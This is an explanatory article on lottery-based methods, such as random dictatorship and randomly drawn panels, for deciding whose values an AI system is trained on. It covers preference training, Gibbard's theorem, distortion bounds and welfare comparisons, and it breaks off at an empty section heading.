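# Randomised procedures for choosing whose values an AI system encodes

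## Whose values, and where chance can enter the choice

Randomised procedures for choosing an AI system's values use a lottery to decide whose idea of good behaviour a developer trains into the system. They address the problem that one chatbot may serve millions of people who want different things from it, and it cannot follow all of them. The developer might pick one person at random and train the system on that person's values, or randomly pick a panel or one of several finished rulebooks. The origins of these methods include sortition, the old practice of filling a deciding body by lot, and the branch of voting theory that studies rules that give each option a probability of winning instead of naming a winner.

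A stakeholder is anyone who stands to gain or lose from how the system behaves, and who therefore might be given a say in its values. A value specification is a full description of how the system should behave, such as a written constitution or one person's complete set of preferences.

### How values get into a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model at this stage may produce repetitive or harmful text. Developers do most of their deliberate shaping of the model after this stage.

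Much of it is preference training, which means fine-tuning a model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

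Training can turn a narrow split among annotators into something close to a fixed policy. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between the answers' scores. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and 55 of every 100 annotators prefer the first. The best-fitting difference is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised optimum in which training multiplies the model's earlier odds between the answers by e^(βd), where β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If those odds were even, the model gives the first answer 55 per cent of the time when β = 1 and 88 per cent of the time when β = 10.

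A constitution replaces many of the annotators with a text. In the original form of constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a model repeatedly revises its answers to fit a principle sampled from the list. A feedback model also picks which of two answers better fits the principles, and the reward model is trained on these choices. Anthropic uses Claude's current constitution to generate example interactions and rankings of responses for training, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026).

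Neither method guarantees how a model will behave. In September 2026, Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution all the time (Harvard Gazette, *One effort to safeguard humanity*, 2026). Whatever a lottery selects is therefore a training target that the model may miss.

### Who settles the values today

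Developers mostly choose the values their AI systems encode. Amanda Askell wrote the majority of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and the company calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly disclaims a constitution in the lawyer's sense, one "flowing from the governed". Microsoft's own code of conduct, published in September 2026, rejects the idea of welfare or legal personhood for AI, while Anthropic professes deep uncertainty about Claude's moral status. Companies have therefore already given different answers to a question on which the public is unlikely to agree.

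In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its equivalent, the Model Spec, as its formal framework for model behaviour. The company wrote in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and it changed parts of the Spec after surveying over 1,000 people.

The decision is harder to see in preference training, because much of it is made when developers recruit annotators, which they have done through marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that whoever chooses the labelling pool thereby decides how much weight each person's preferences carry.

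### Why disagreement makes this a collective choice

*Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) notes that training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse some harmless ones, and that the parties affected by a deployment differ in how they weigh wrongful refusals against harmful answers. More data will not remove that conflict. Standard preference training assumes that annotators share one standard and depart from it only by random error, so it cannot distinguish a disagreement over values from a careless mistake. Halpern and colleagues conclude that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward model means combining their preferences under a rule that the training method does not state. Constitutions raise the same problem, since somebody must choose the principles and resolve conflicts between them.

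LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly while serving one group's goals at another's expense. Calling a system "aligned" therefore requires saying for whom, which LaCroix treats as a question of governance that technical design alone cannot answer.

Iason Gabriel of DeepMind had explained six years earlier why discovering the correct morality would not settle the matter either. No moral theory now on offer is likely to capture the whole truth, Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Even if one did, its discoverers could not expect to persuade everybody else by evidence and reason, because people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, a point he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. Building the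 theory into powerful machines anyway would impose it on those who reject it. Gabriel therefore restated the task as finding a fair process for choosing principles, and he examined three candidates:

- looking for principles that different traditions already endorse, with human rights as the leading case;
- asking what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society;
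- adding up individual views, or putting principles to discussion and a vote.

None of these is a lottery. But Gabriel also asked that the process give no party an arbitrary advantage. A draw with equal chances seems to meet that condition before the result is known, though the winner may then hold an advantage gained only by chance.

The third candidate belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. A rule takes a set of options and each person's ranking of them (or the benefit each person would get from them) and produces a result. Different rules can produce different results from the same rankings. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options (call them A, B and C) in which three well-known rules, the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs, each produce a different winner. The same voters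 form a majority cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet four conditions for combining individual rankings into a collective one. The rule must accept any set of individual rankings, always return a complete and consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options using only how people rank those two. In a dictatorship, one fixed person always prevails. Choosing that person by lot gives a different kind of rule, because its result is a set of probabilities and everyone in the draw has a chance of being chosen.

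### A worked example

Suppose 100 stakeholders must share one system. Of these, 45 want specification A, 35 want B and 20 want C. Everyone ranks a compromise, K, second. Each person values their favourite at 1, K at 0.8 and the other two options at 0.

| Specification | Favourite of | Total benefit | Head-to-head vote against K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45 | loses 45 to 55 |
| B | 35 | 35 | loses 35 to 65 |
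| C | 20 | 20 | loses 20 to 80 |
| K | 0 | 80 | – |

If people vote only for their favourite, A wins and 55 people get nothing. Averaging everyone's preferences selects K, because K has the highest utilitarian welfare (the sum of the benefits to everyone affected). K also beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Idealised preference training would favour K too. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the fitted scores rank options by how often each wins a comparison against a randomly chosen rival. Counting indifference as half a win, K wins 67 per cent of these comparisons, A 54, B 46 and C 33.

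Averaging looks better than a lottery when such a good compromise is available, but only if people report honestly. Suppose supporters of A start reporting that K is worth nothing to them. After 43 of them have done so, K's total is 45.6, which still beats A's 45. The forty-fourth brings K down to 44.8, and A wins. That person has gained by misreporting, so averaging is not strategyproof, since under a strategyproof rule nobody can ever gain this way, whatever the others report. The case for averaging also depends on the options including a compromise like K that is worth more than 0.45 to people on average.

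### Five places where a draw can enter

Chance can decide different things, and in each case the result departs from averaging in its own way.

- One person is the prize-winner. The organiser draws a stakeholder and trains the system on what that person most wants, a rule that goes by the name of random dictatorship or random ballot and that Allan Gibbard's theorem of 1977 links to strategyproofness. With equal chances, A results 45 per cent of the time, B 35 and C 20. Averaging lets all 100 preferences bear on the outcome; here 99 of them stop mattering after the draw, and K, nobody's favourite, never wins.
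- The system draws a new person for each question and answers as that person would wish. If every question divides people in the same way, about 45 per cent of answers follow A, 35 per cent B and 20 per cent C. Each group gets its share over many conversations, whereas averaging would settle every question of the same kind identically.
- Organisers compute probabilities over the options from people's votes. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other option or lottery beats in expected majority margin. It gives K probability 1 in the example, since K beats everything else, and spreads the probability only when no option does so. Unlike averaging, it counts how many people prefer one option to another and ignores how strongly they do.
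- A panel drawn by lot from the pool of eligible people supplies the preferences for training, or chooses the specification. Its members may well average their preferences, but the average covers only them. A panel of ten drawn at random from the 100 would contain no supporter of C about one time in ten.
- Stakeholders bargain first, and a draw decides only if they fail to agree. The odds matter even if the draw never happens, because they fix the disagreement point against which each side judges an offer. Under an equal-chance draw of one person, a supporter of A can expect 0.45 and a supporter of C 0.2, so all sides do better by accepting K at 0.8. Averaging requires someone to add one person's benefit to another's, while here each party need only compare an offer with its own prospects.

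How fair a draw looks depends partly on when one judges it. If one person is to be drawn, then before the draw (ex ante) all 100 stakeholders have the same chance of being chosen, but afterwards (ex post) one group has everything it wanted and the others have nothing.

### How developed the idea is

The technical literature consists of a handful of papers. Conitzer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that fairness might count against always giving the same answer to a controversial question, and pointed to existing work on voting rules that output probabilities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applied one such rule to language models. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that random dictatorship satisfies all four of the paper's conditions for a good rule, but that no algorithm can implement it using only pooled pairwise preferences. For example, if half of a population ranks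 three options x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x, every pair ties. Every pair also ties if the halves rank them y, x, z and z, x, y, even though the favourites are now y and z instead of x and z.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove theorems about random dictatorship and calculate its effects using four sets of recorded human choices, including those of 2,387 annotators comparing chatbot responses. None of the calculations involved a deployed system. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, from October 2026, addresses the practical problem of finding a lottery over versions of a model that few stakeholders would reject, when each yes-or-no answer from a stakeholder may require an evaluation run or a human review. Beyond these papers, there is some philosophy, notably John Broome's theory of fairness, and discussion on online forums.

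Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve two-year terms and choose three model constitutions from submissions. Developers who want federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three.

As of October 2026, no developer is publicly known to have drawn lots for a model's values, but something close to a lottery may happen by accident. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that training on pooled comparisons can have the same expected effect on each person's welfare as picking an annotator at random for each question and following their choice. The proof assumes that benefits depend linearly on measured features of the answers, that the questions in training match those in use, and that the model answers in proportion to its fitted scores, as with β = 1. Each annotator's chance of deciding a question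 then equals their share of the training labels on it.

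## Drawing one person to decide

Random dictatorship is the simplest of these draws. The organiser fixes a list of options and assigns the stakeholders weights that sum to one. The weights are usually equal, though an organiser might give more weight to the people the system affects most. Each stakeholder submits a ranking of the options. The organiser then draws one stakeholder at random, with probability equal to their weight, and trains the system on that person's first choice. An option's chance of winning is therefore the total weight of the people who ranked it first.

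The outcome depends only on the first choice of the person drawn, so the organiser could draw the name first and then ask that person what they want. This would save work if each participant would otherwise have to submit a full value specification, but anyone hoping to bribe or threaten the winner would know whom to approach before the choice is made.

### Origins

The economist Richard Zeckhauser began the study of voting over lotteries in 1969 and discussed a "random dictator system" in 1973. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described the same procedure that year. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) describes a version in which everyone puts a ballot in a hat and the group adopts the first choice on the ballot drawn. He introduced it as an "unattractive" example.

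The legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar was more sympathetic. In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984), he argued that existing elections are said to count votes equally but produce legislatures that fail to represent the whole community. As a thought experiment, he described a system in which citizens vote in local districts as they do now, but one ballot drawn at random decides each district. In *Lottery Voting* (1995), he imagined officials pulling that ballot from a twirling drum, so that a candidate with 20 per cent of the votes has a 20 per cent chance of the seat.

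The luck evens out over many districts. Suppose three parties have 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the vote in each of 100 districts. Ordinary elections would give the largest party every seat. More than 95 per cent of the time, lottery voting would give it between 35 and 55 seats. Amar thought the method could work only for choosing representatives, who then make policy, and not for deciding issues directly. That restriction counts against using a single draw to settle an AI system's values, because there are no other draws to balance an unlucky result.

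### Why lying cannot help

A stakeholder with weight w whose true favourite is x lowers their expected benefit by reporting y instead. The lie matters only if the organiser draws them, in which case they get y when they could have had x. It therefore changes their expected benefit by w(u(y) − u(x)), where u(x) is the benefit they get from x. This change is negative because x is their favourite. This holds whatever the others report, so nobody has to guess how other people will vote.

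In the running example, the compromise K is worth 0.8 to everyone. A supporter of C who names K instead lowers C's chance from 20 to 19 per cent and raises K's from 0 to 1 per cent, so their expected benefit falls from 0.2 to 0.198.

This protection covers only people acting alone. If all 100 stakeholders agreed to name K, K would certainly win and everyone would get 0.8, whereas honest reports give a supporter of A an expected 0.45 and everyone else less. But the pact would be fragile, because a supporter of A who broke it while the other 99 kept to it would raise their own expected benefit from 0.8 to 0.802.

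### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard proved that every rule with this protection, called strategyproofness, is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A rule is unilateral if only one fixed voter can affect the result, and duple if one fixed pair of options always gets all the probability. The theorem covers rules that take a strict ranking of a finite set of options from each voter and return a probability for each option. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected benefit by misreporting their ranking, whatever benefits lie behind their true ranking.

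The converse holds only if the rules in the mixture meet two more conditions. Moving an option up a voter's ranking must never lower its chance of winning. And reordering a voter's top few options among themselves, or the options below them, must not change the total probability that one of those top few wins.

Gibbard credits the economist Hugo Sonnenschein with a corollary that leads to random dictatorship. A rule is ex post efficient, or ex post Pareto optimal, if it never gives any probability to an option when everyone ranks some other option above it. With at least three options, any strategyproof rule that meets this condition must be a probability mixture of dictatorships, which means drawing one person with fixed weights. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, the weights must be equal, because otherwise two people could change the odds by swapping ballots.

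The case for random dictatorship depends heavily on the efficiency condition. Gibbard gives another strategyproof rule, in which the organiser draws two options at random and the voters choose between them by majority. In the running example, K wins whenever the organiser draws it, which is half the time. If indifferent voters abstain, A wins a third of the time and B a sixth, and the average benefit is 0.608. The rule fails the efficiency condition because the organiser may draw two bad options. If the list also contained two specifications that everybody ranked below all the others, the organiser would draw that pair one time in 15. An organiser who can remove such options beforehand has less reason to insist on the condition, and so less reason to choose random dictatorship.

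Gibbard judged all mixtures of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions" and concluded that preventing manipulation did not justify using them. His theorem is nevertheless sometimes taken as an argument for random dictatorship.

In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) reach the same rule by an argument that does not depend on honesty. They treat each person's choices as partly random and require society to respect certain unanimous agreements about probabilities. For example, if everyone would choose one option more often than another, society must do so too. They prove that society must then choose as if it had drawn one person, with fixed weights, and let that person decide. Their result does not require comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

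### Ties

Gibbard's theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options. Real stakeholders often will be indifferent, since a person may care a lot about how a chatbot discusses politics but have no view on much else in its specification. Ties low in a ranking don't affect the result, but the person drawn may have several options tied for first.

Random serial dictatorship lets other people choose among the options the first person ranks equally. The organiser puts everyone in a random order. The first person keeps only their favourites, the second keeps what they like best among those, and so on. If several options remain at the end, the organiser picks one at random. People still do best by reporting their preferences honestly, but *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties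 can be both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

Four people and four options are enough to show the inefficiency:

| Person | Joint favourites | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W and Y | X | Z |
| 2 | W and Z | X | Y |
| 3 | X and Y | W | Z |
| 4 | X and Z | W | Y |

Random serial dictatorship selects W and X a third of the time each, and Y and Z a sixth of the time each. A coin toss between W and X would be better for all four people. Each would still get a favourite half the time, but would never get their last choice, which random serial dictatorship gives them a sixth of the time.

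### What the draw costs

In the running example, random dictatorship gives 45 people a 0.45 chance of a benefit of 1, 35 people a 0.35 chance and 20 people a 0.2 chance. The average benefit is 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.2² = 0.365, less than half of what each person would get from K, which random dictatorship never selects.

| Rule | Chances of winning | Expected benefit to supporters of A, B, C | Average |
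|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | A 45%, B 35%, C 20% | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.365 |
| Plurality voting | A 100% | 1, 0, 0 | 0.45 |
| Random pair, then majority | K 50%, A 33%, B 17% | 0.73, 0.57, 0.40 | 0.608 |
| Averaging honest reports | K 100% | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 |

Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, does better on average than random dictatorship. If people benefit only when their first choice wins, it never does worse, because the random draw sometimes picks someone from a smaller group. However, random dictatorship gives supporters of C a one-in-five chance of getting their first choice, while plurality voting gives them none. It also gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences, whereas under plurality voting the supporters of B and C could defeat A by voting for K.

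Random dictatorship is efficient ex post. Whatever wins is somebody's favourite, so no other option could be better for everyone. If the organiser draws a supporter of A, for instance, replacing A with K would leave 45 people worse off. Before the draw, though, everyone would exchange the lottery for K. A supporter of A would gain 0.35, and a supporter of C would gain 0.6. Everyone would still make the exchange if K were worth only 0.46.

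Adjusting the weights cannot solve this problem. Gibbard's second corollary shows that, with at least three options, a fixed dictator is the only strategyproof rule that never produces a lottery when another lottery would be better for everyone. To prove this, Gibbard takes any draw that more than one person could win and finds preferences under which every voter would prefer the certainty of a compromise like K to the lottery.

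The loss can be much larger than in this example. If each of the 100 stakeholders had a different favourite and still valued K at 0.8, random dictatorship would give an average benefit of 0.01, one-eightieth of what K provides. The usual measure of this loss is distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable utilitarian welfare to the welfare the rule achieves. Without further assumptions about people's preferences, random dictatorship's distortion has no upper limit.

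### When preferences are distances

One way to obtain a limit is to assume that disagreement works like distance. Anshelevich and Postl (2017), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, place every voter and every option at a point in a space, and voters rank closer options higher. The distances must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The organiser sees the rankings but not the distances. Distortion here is the expected total distance from the voters to the rule's choice, divided by the lowest possible total distance, again in the worst case, so a perfect rule would score 1.

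With n voters, random dictatorship has a distortion of 3 − 2/n, or 2.98 for 100 voters. The upper limit follows from the triangle inequality. Let o be the option with the smallest total distance from the voters, and suppose the organiser draws voter i, whose favourite is t. Voter i is at least as close to t as to o. Any other voter j's distance to t is at most the sum of the distances from j to o, from o to i and from i to t, which is at most j's distance to o plus twice i's distance to o. Summed over all voters and averaged over all possible draws, the first part comes to about the smallest total distance and the second to about twice that. The exact figure is a little below 3 because voter i's own distance to t is at most i's distance to o, with nothing added.

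The limit on distortion is lower when people strongly prefer their first choice to their second. If everyone's cost from their favourite is less than α times their cost from their second choice, where α is a fraction, the distortion is at most 2 + α − 2/n.

No rule that picks a winner without chance can guarantee a distortion below 3. Shah explains why in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, using an example in which two voters disagree about two options. One voter might be located at their favourite while the other is halfway between the options. The first voter's favourite is then a third as far from the voters in total as the other option. But the rankings do not reveal which voter is in the middle, so a rule without chance may choose the option with three times the total distance. A coin toss gives twice the minimum total distance on average, and no rule can guarantee less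 in this case.

Random dictatorship does as well as any rule that always selects some voter's first choice. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that such rules cannot have a distortion below 3 in general. They prove that another kind of lottery achieves 2.1248, and earlier work had shown that no rule can go below 2.11264. Any rule with a distortion below 3 must sometimes select an option, like K, that nobody puts first. By Gibbard's first corollary, it must also give up either strategyproofness or ex post efficiency.

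These figures are reassuring only to the extent that disagreements about AI behaviour resemble distances, and those in the running example do not. If a person's distance from an option is 1 minus the benefit they get from it, the average distance is 0.635 under random dictatorship and 0.2 under K. The ratio is about 3.2, which is above the supposed maximum of 3. This can happen because the example breaks the triangle inequality. A supporter of A is 0.2 from K, and K is 0.2 from a supporter of C who is located at C, so the supporter of A should be at most 0.4 from C. The example puts that distance at 1. People who could all accept the same compromise may still find one another's first choices intolerable, and the bound of 3 does not apply then.

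Even where the bound applies, it limits only the average over draws. Suppose 99 people are at one specification and the hundredth is at another, one unit away. The total distance from all 100 people is 1 for the first specification and 99 for the second. Random dictatorship has an expected total distance of 1.98, well within the bound. But there is a one in a hundred chance that the organiser draws the outlier, which makes the total distance 99 times the minimum.

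### A cruel or reckless winner

The outlier might also be dangerous. This objection came up in a debate about whose wishes a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed that it act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He favoured including all of humankind, while others discussed extrapolating the wishes of one person or a small group.

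The case against relying on one person was that the person might be a psychopath, with values hostile to other people. More knowledge and clearer thinking might bring out that person's humane side, but nobody could count on it. Gibbard's theorem doesn't remove this risk, since a rule can be strategyproof and ex post efficient and still carry out a cruel person's honest first choice.

A small chance of drawing someone dangerous can outweigh all the other possible outcomes. Suppose one of 100 stakeholders would choose a specification that harms each of the others 100 times as much as their own favourite would benefit them. In an equal-chance draw, the expected harm to each of the others from that person winning is then as large as the benefit of getting their favourite for certain. Averaging would still count the dangerous person's preferences, but against those of 99 other people. Limits on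 what the winner may choose would reduce the danger, though somebody would have to set them.

One participant in the debate wanted to rely on winners of the scientific Nobel prizes, partly because scanning every human brain might be impractical. Critics answered that scientific talent does not prove good character and that the laureates were too much alike. One critic suggested choosing a subset of humanity by lottery instead, which would solve most of the practical difficulties without singling out an elite.

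A larger draw makes it much less likely that dangerous people will be in control. If one person in 100 is dangerous and the organiser draws 25 at random from a large population, the chance that most of the group is dangerous is less than one in a billion billion. The chance that the group includes at least one dangerous person is still about 22 per cent, so the protection depends on no member being able to decide alone. It also depends on dangerous values being rare. Yudkowsky saw a real possibility that the extrapolated wishes of most people would not be kind, and a larger sample would have the same problem.

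### Drawing a moral theory

The same procedure can choose between moral theories instead of people. Someone who is unsure which theory is right could draw one at random, with chances equal to their credence (degree of belief) in each. An online proposal called this the sortition model of moral uncertainty. In its example, a person has 1 per cent credence in Kantian ethics, 30.42 per cent in average utilitarianism (which seeks the highest average welfare) and 68.58 per cent in total utilitarianism (which seeks the highest total). The person lays these shares end to end from 0 to 100 and picks a random number in that range. A draw of 31 falls within the second share, so they act as an average utilitarian. They can draw again whenever their credences change, or at fixed intervals.

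The model has some advantages over always following the theory one finds most credible. A theory with 50 per cent credence does not always override a rival with 49 per cent. Splitting a theory into several variants does not change the total chance that one of them is chosen. The person also never has to compare amounts of value across theories, which is the main difficulty with weighting each theory's verdict by its credence and adding up the results.

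The model's main fault is that it does not account for how much is at stake for each theory. One critic imagined a person with equal credence in average and total utilitarianism who must decide whether to restrict the growth of an animal population. The restriction scores +5 under average utilitarianism and −100 under total utilitarianism, and doing nothing scores 0 under both. If the two scales are comparable, the restriction has an expected value of −47.5, but the sortition model recommends it half the time. Random dictatorship ignores K for much the same reason, because it does not account for how strongly people feel about options other than their first choice.

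A defender replied that giving weight to stakes lets a theory with very little credence determine every decision if it implies that the stakes are enormous. The reply has some force, but it supports limiting the influence of extreme claims, not ignoring moderate differences in stakes like the one in the animal example.

Repeated draws have a further drawback. Suppose a person has 55 per cent credence in one theory and 45 per cent in another, and switching from one course of action to the other does a small harm according to both. If they redraw 100 times, they will switch about 50 times. The accumulated harm may leave them worse off, according to either theory, than if they had drawn once and kept to the result.

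## Drawing afresh for each question, or training one model to act like the lottery

The organiser could draw one person to settle every question, draw afresh for each question, or train a single model whose answers vary roughly as the lottery's would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, all three arrangements give each person the same expected welfare.

### The impact vector

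The proof summarises a model's behaviour as a short list of numbers, called its impact vector. Suppose answers differ in only two features, frankness and warmth. Each person gives each feature a weight, which may be negative, and an answer's benefit to that person is the weighted sum of its features. Averaged over all the questions the model will face, the impact vector shows how much more of each feature the model delivers than it would by tossing a coin between two possible answers to each question.

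In symbols, let α_z be the features of the first answer to question z minus those of the second, and let p_z be the chance that the model gives the first answer. The impact is

ψ = E_z[(p_z − ½) α_z],

where E_z is the average over questions, weighted by how often each comes up. A person with weights θ_n gains α_z·θ_n if the model gives the first answer instead of the second. (The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.) Counting a coin toss as zero, the person's welfare is the average of (p_z − ½) α_z·θ_n. Their weights are the same for every question, so they can come outside the average, which leaves

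U_n = θ_n·ψ.

Welfare is therefore linear in the impact. If one impact lies halfway between two others, everyone's welfare under it lies halfway too.

Take two people, Mira and Joel, and two equally common questions. The first answer to question 1 is two points franker than the second and one point colder. The first answer to question 2 is two points warmer. Mira gives frankness a weight of 3 and warmth a weight of 1, so she wants the first answer to both questions. Joel's weights are −1 and 2, so he wants the second answer to question 1 and the first answer to question 2.

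| How the system answers | Impact (frankness, warmth) | Mira's welfare | Joel's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Mira wishes | (0.5, 0.25) | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| As Joel wishes | (−0.5, 0.75) | −0.75 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Equal-chance draw, on average | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

### One draw, many draws or one model

If a single draw settles both questions, the system follows the first row half the time and the second row the other half, and the average is the third row. If the system draws afresh for each question, it gives each answer to question 1 half the time, so that question adds nothing to the expected impact. Mira and Joel agree about question 2, so the system always gives the answer they want. The expected impact is again (0, 0.5). The two methods have the same expected impact for any number of people and questions, because the average does not depend on whether the questions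 share a draw.

Reporting honestly is also equally safe either way, because a person's expected welfare depends only on the expected impact. The organiser must fix everyone's chance of being drawn before the reports arrive.

A literal lottery might require a separate model for each person, or a shared model with a separate add-on for each. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can be enough. They assume that the model also gives each feature a weight and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference between two answers' scores into a probability. Each impact strictly inside the achievable range then corresponds to some set of weights. The lottery's expected impact is an average of achievable impacts, so it lies inside the range or on its edge. If it is on the edge, a single model can come as close to it as the developer likes but cannot match it exactly.

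Mira and Joel are an edge case because the lottery always gives the answer they both want to question 2, whereas a model of this kind always has some chance of giving the other answer. With weights of 1.5 for frankness and 3 for warmth, the model gives each answer to question 1 half the time and the answer they both want to question 2 about 99.8 per cent of the time. Larger weights in the same ratio bring it closer to the lottery.

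The single model matches the lottery in total, but not necessarily on each question. Suppose there is only one feature, which 60 people want more of and 40 want less of. Two questions are equally common, and their answers differ in this feature by one point on the first and three on the second. On each question, the lottery picks the answer the 60 prefer 60 per cent of the time. The single model with the same impact picks it about 54 per cent of the time on the first question and 62 per cent on the second. If users ask the second question more often than the developer expected, the totals no longer match. A literal lottery avoids this problem because its odds don't depend on which questions people ask.

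The assumption that benefits are weighted sums also weakens the case for using a lottery at all. Gibbard's theorem allows people to have any ranking of the options. Wojtowicz and colleagues allow fewer kinds of preference, which makes more rules strategyproof, including a separate majority vote on each question.

### Ordinary training as a hidden lottery

Linearity also explains why ordinary preference training can act like a lottery that picks a random labeller for each question. Training fits one set of weights to everyone's labels. At the best fit, the answers the model picks have the same average features as the answers the labellers picked. The model's impact therefore depends only on the share of labels each answer received, and copying a random labeller for each question would produce the same shares.

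Wojtowicz and colleagues add two conditions for this hidden lottery to be a random dictatorship. Labellers must always choose the answer they prefer, without random error, and each labeller's share of the labels must be the same on every question. If nurses label most of the medical questions, for example, they have more influence on medicine than on other topics, so labellers' chances of being drawn vary by topic.

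When labellers do make random errors, they have a reason to exaggerate. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone whose benefits from two answers differ by 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. If they labelled as though the difference were 3, they would pick it 95 per cent of the time and pull the model further towards their own view. Exaggerating more would always help them further. The advantage shrinks quickly as honest labellers become more consistent, since someone who already picks their preferred answer 99 per cent of the time has little to gain.

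*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof version of RLHF, meaning one that prevents such manipulation, falls short of the best possible policy by a constant amount.

A language model may resemble a lottery even before preference training. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* compares a model trained only to predict text with a random dictatorship among the people who wrote its training data. People who wrote more of the data are more likely to be drawn, so they have more influence.

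### A minority that cares intensely

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship's distortion has no upper limit, even when benefits are linear. The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite.

Suppose a developer must decide whether a storytelling system should describe violence in graphic detail. Of 100 users, 95 would each gain 1 unit of benefit from the detail. The other five have survived violence, and each would lose 20 units. Leaving the detail out is better overall, because the five would lose a total of 100 units from it and the others would gain 95. Compared with a coin toss, always leaving it out raises total welfare by half the difference, or 2.5 units on average, while the lottery, which includes the detail 95 per cent of the time, lowers it by 2.25.

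The missed compromise K in the running example had a different cause. Here there are only two options, and the lottery does badly because it depends on how many people are on each side and takes no account of how strongly they feel. Majority rule has the same fault and does slightly worse, lowering total welfare by 2.5. Averaging gets the right answer if everyone is honest, but the majority could easily prevent this by exaggerating. If each of the 95 claimed to gain 1.1 units, their total would be 104.5, more than the survivors' 100.

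### Tests on recorded choices

To see how much the lottery loses in less extreme cases, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from four sets of recorded choices. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on features such as years spent waiting and years of life gained. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity chose where donations should go. The third was a large collection of trolley problems, in which people decide which of two groups to save. In the fourth, 2,387 annotators compared chatbot answers.

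They then calculated how much total welfare an equal-chance random dictatorship would lose compared with averaging everyone's true weights.

| Choices about | Average size of the majority | Welfare lost by the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 76% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 71% | 41.8% |

The lottery lost more where people were more evenly divided, but its loss did not approach the theoretical maximum in any of the four cases. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features were good but disagreed about how much they mattered. On trolley problems and chatbot answers, many disagreed about which features were good.

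Some of the chatbot annotators were worse off under the lottery than they would have been under a coin toss, but this was also true under averaging and ordinary RLHF. When people chose consistently, the lottery distributed welfare most evenly of the three in all four datasets.

These percentages depend on treating consistency as a sign of strong feeling. The statistical model gives large weights to people whose choices are predictable, so someone who cares deeply but finds the choices difficult may appear nearly indifferent. The calculation for the chatbot data also reduces each answer to 15 features, and the paper does not claim that 15 would be enough in practice.

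The assumption of linear benefits held up better. The researchers refitted the data with squared terms, so that a feature could matter more or less as its amount increased. This clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation. Wrongly treating benefits as linear would have reduced total welfare by about 1 per cent there, and by at most 4 per cent in the other datasets.

### Protecting people with a floor

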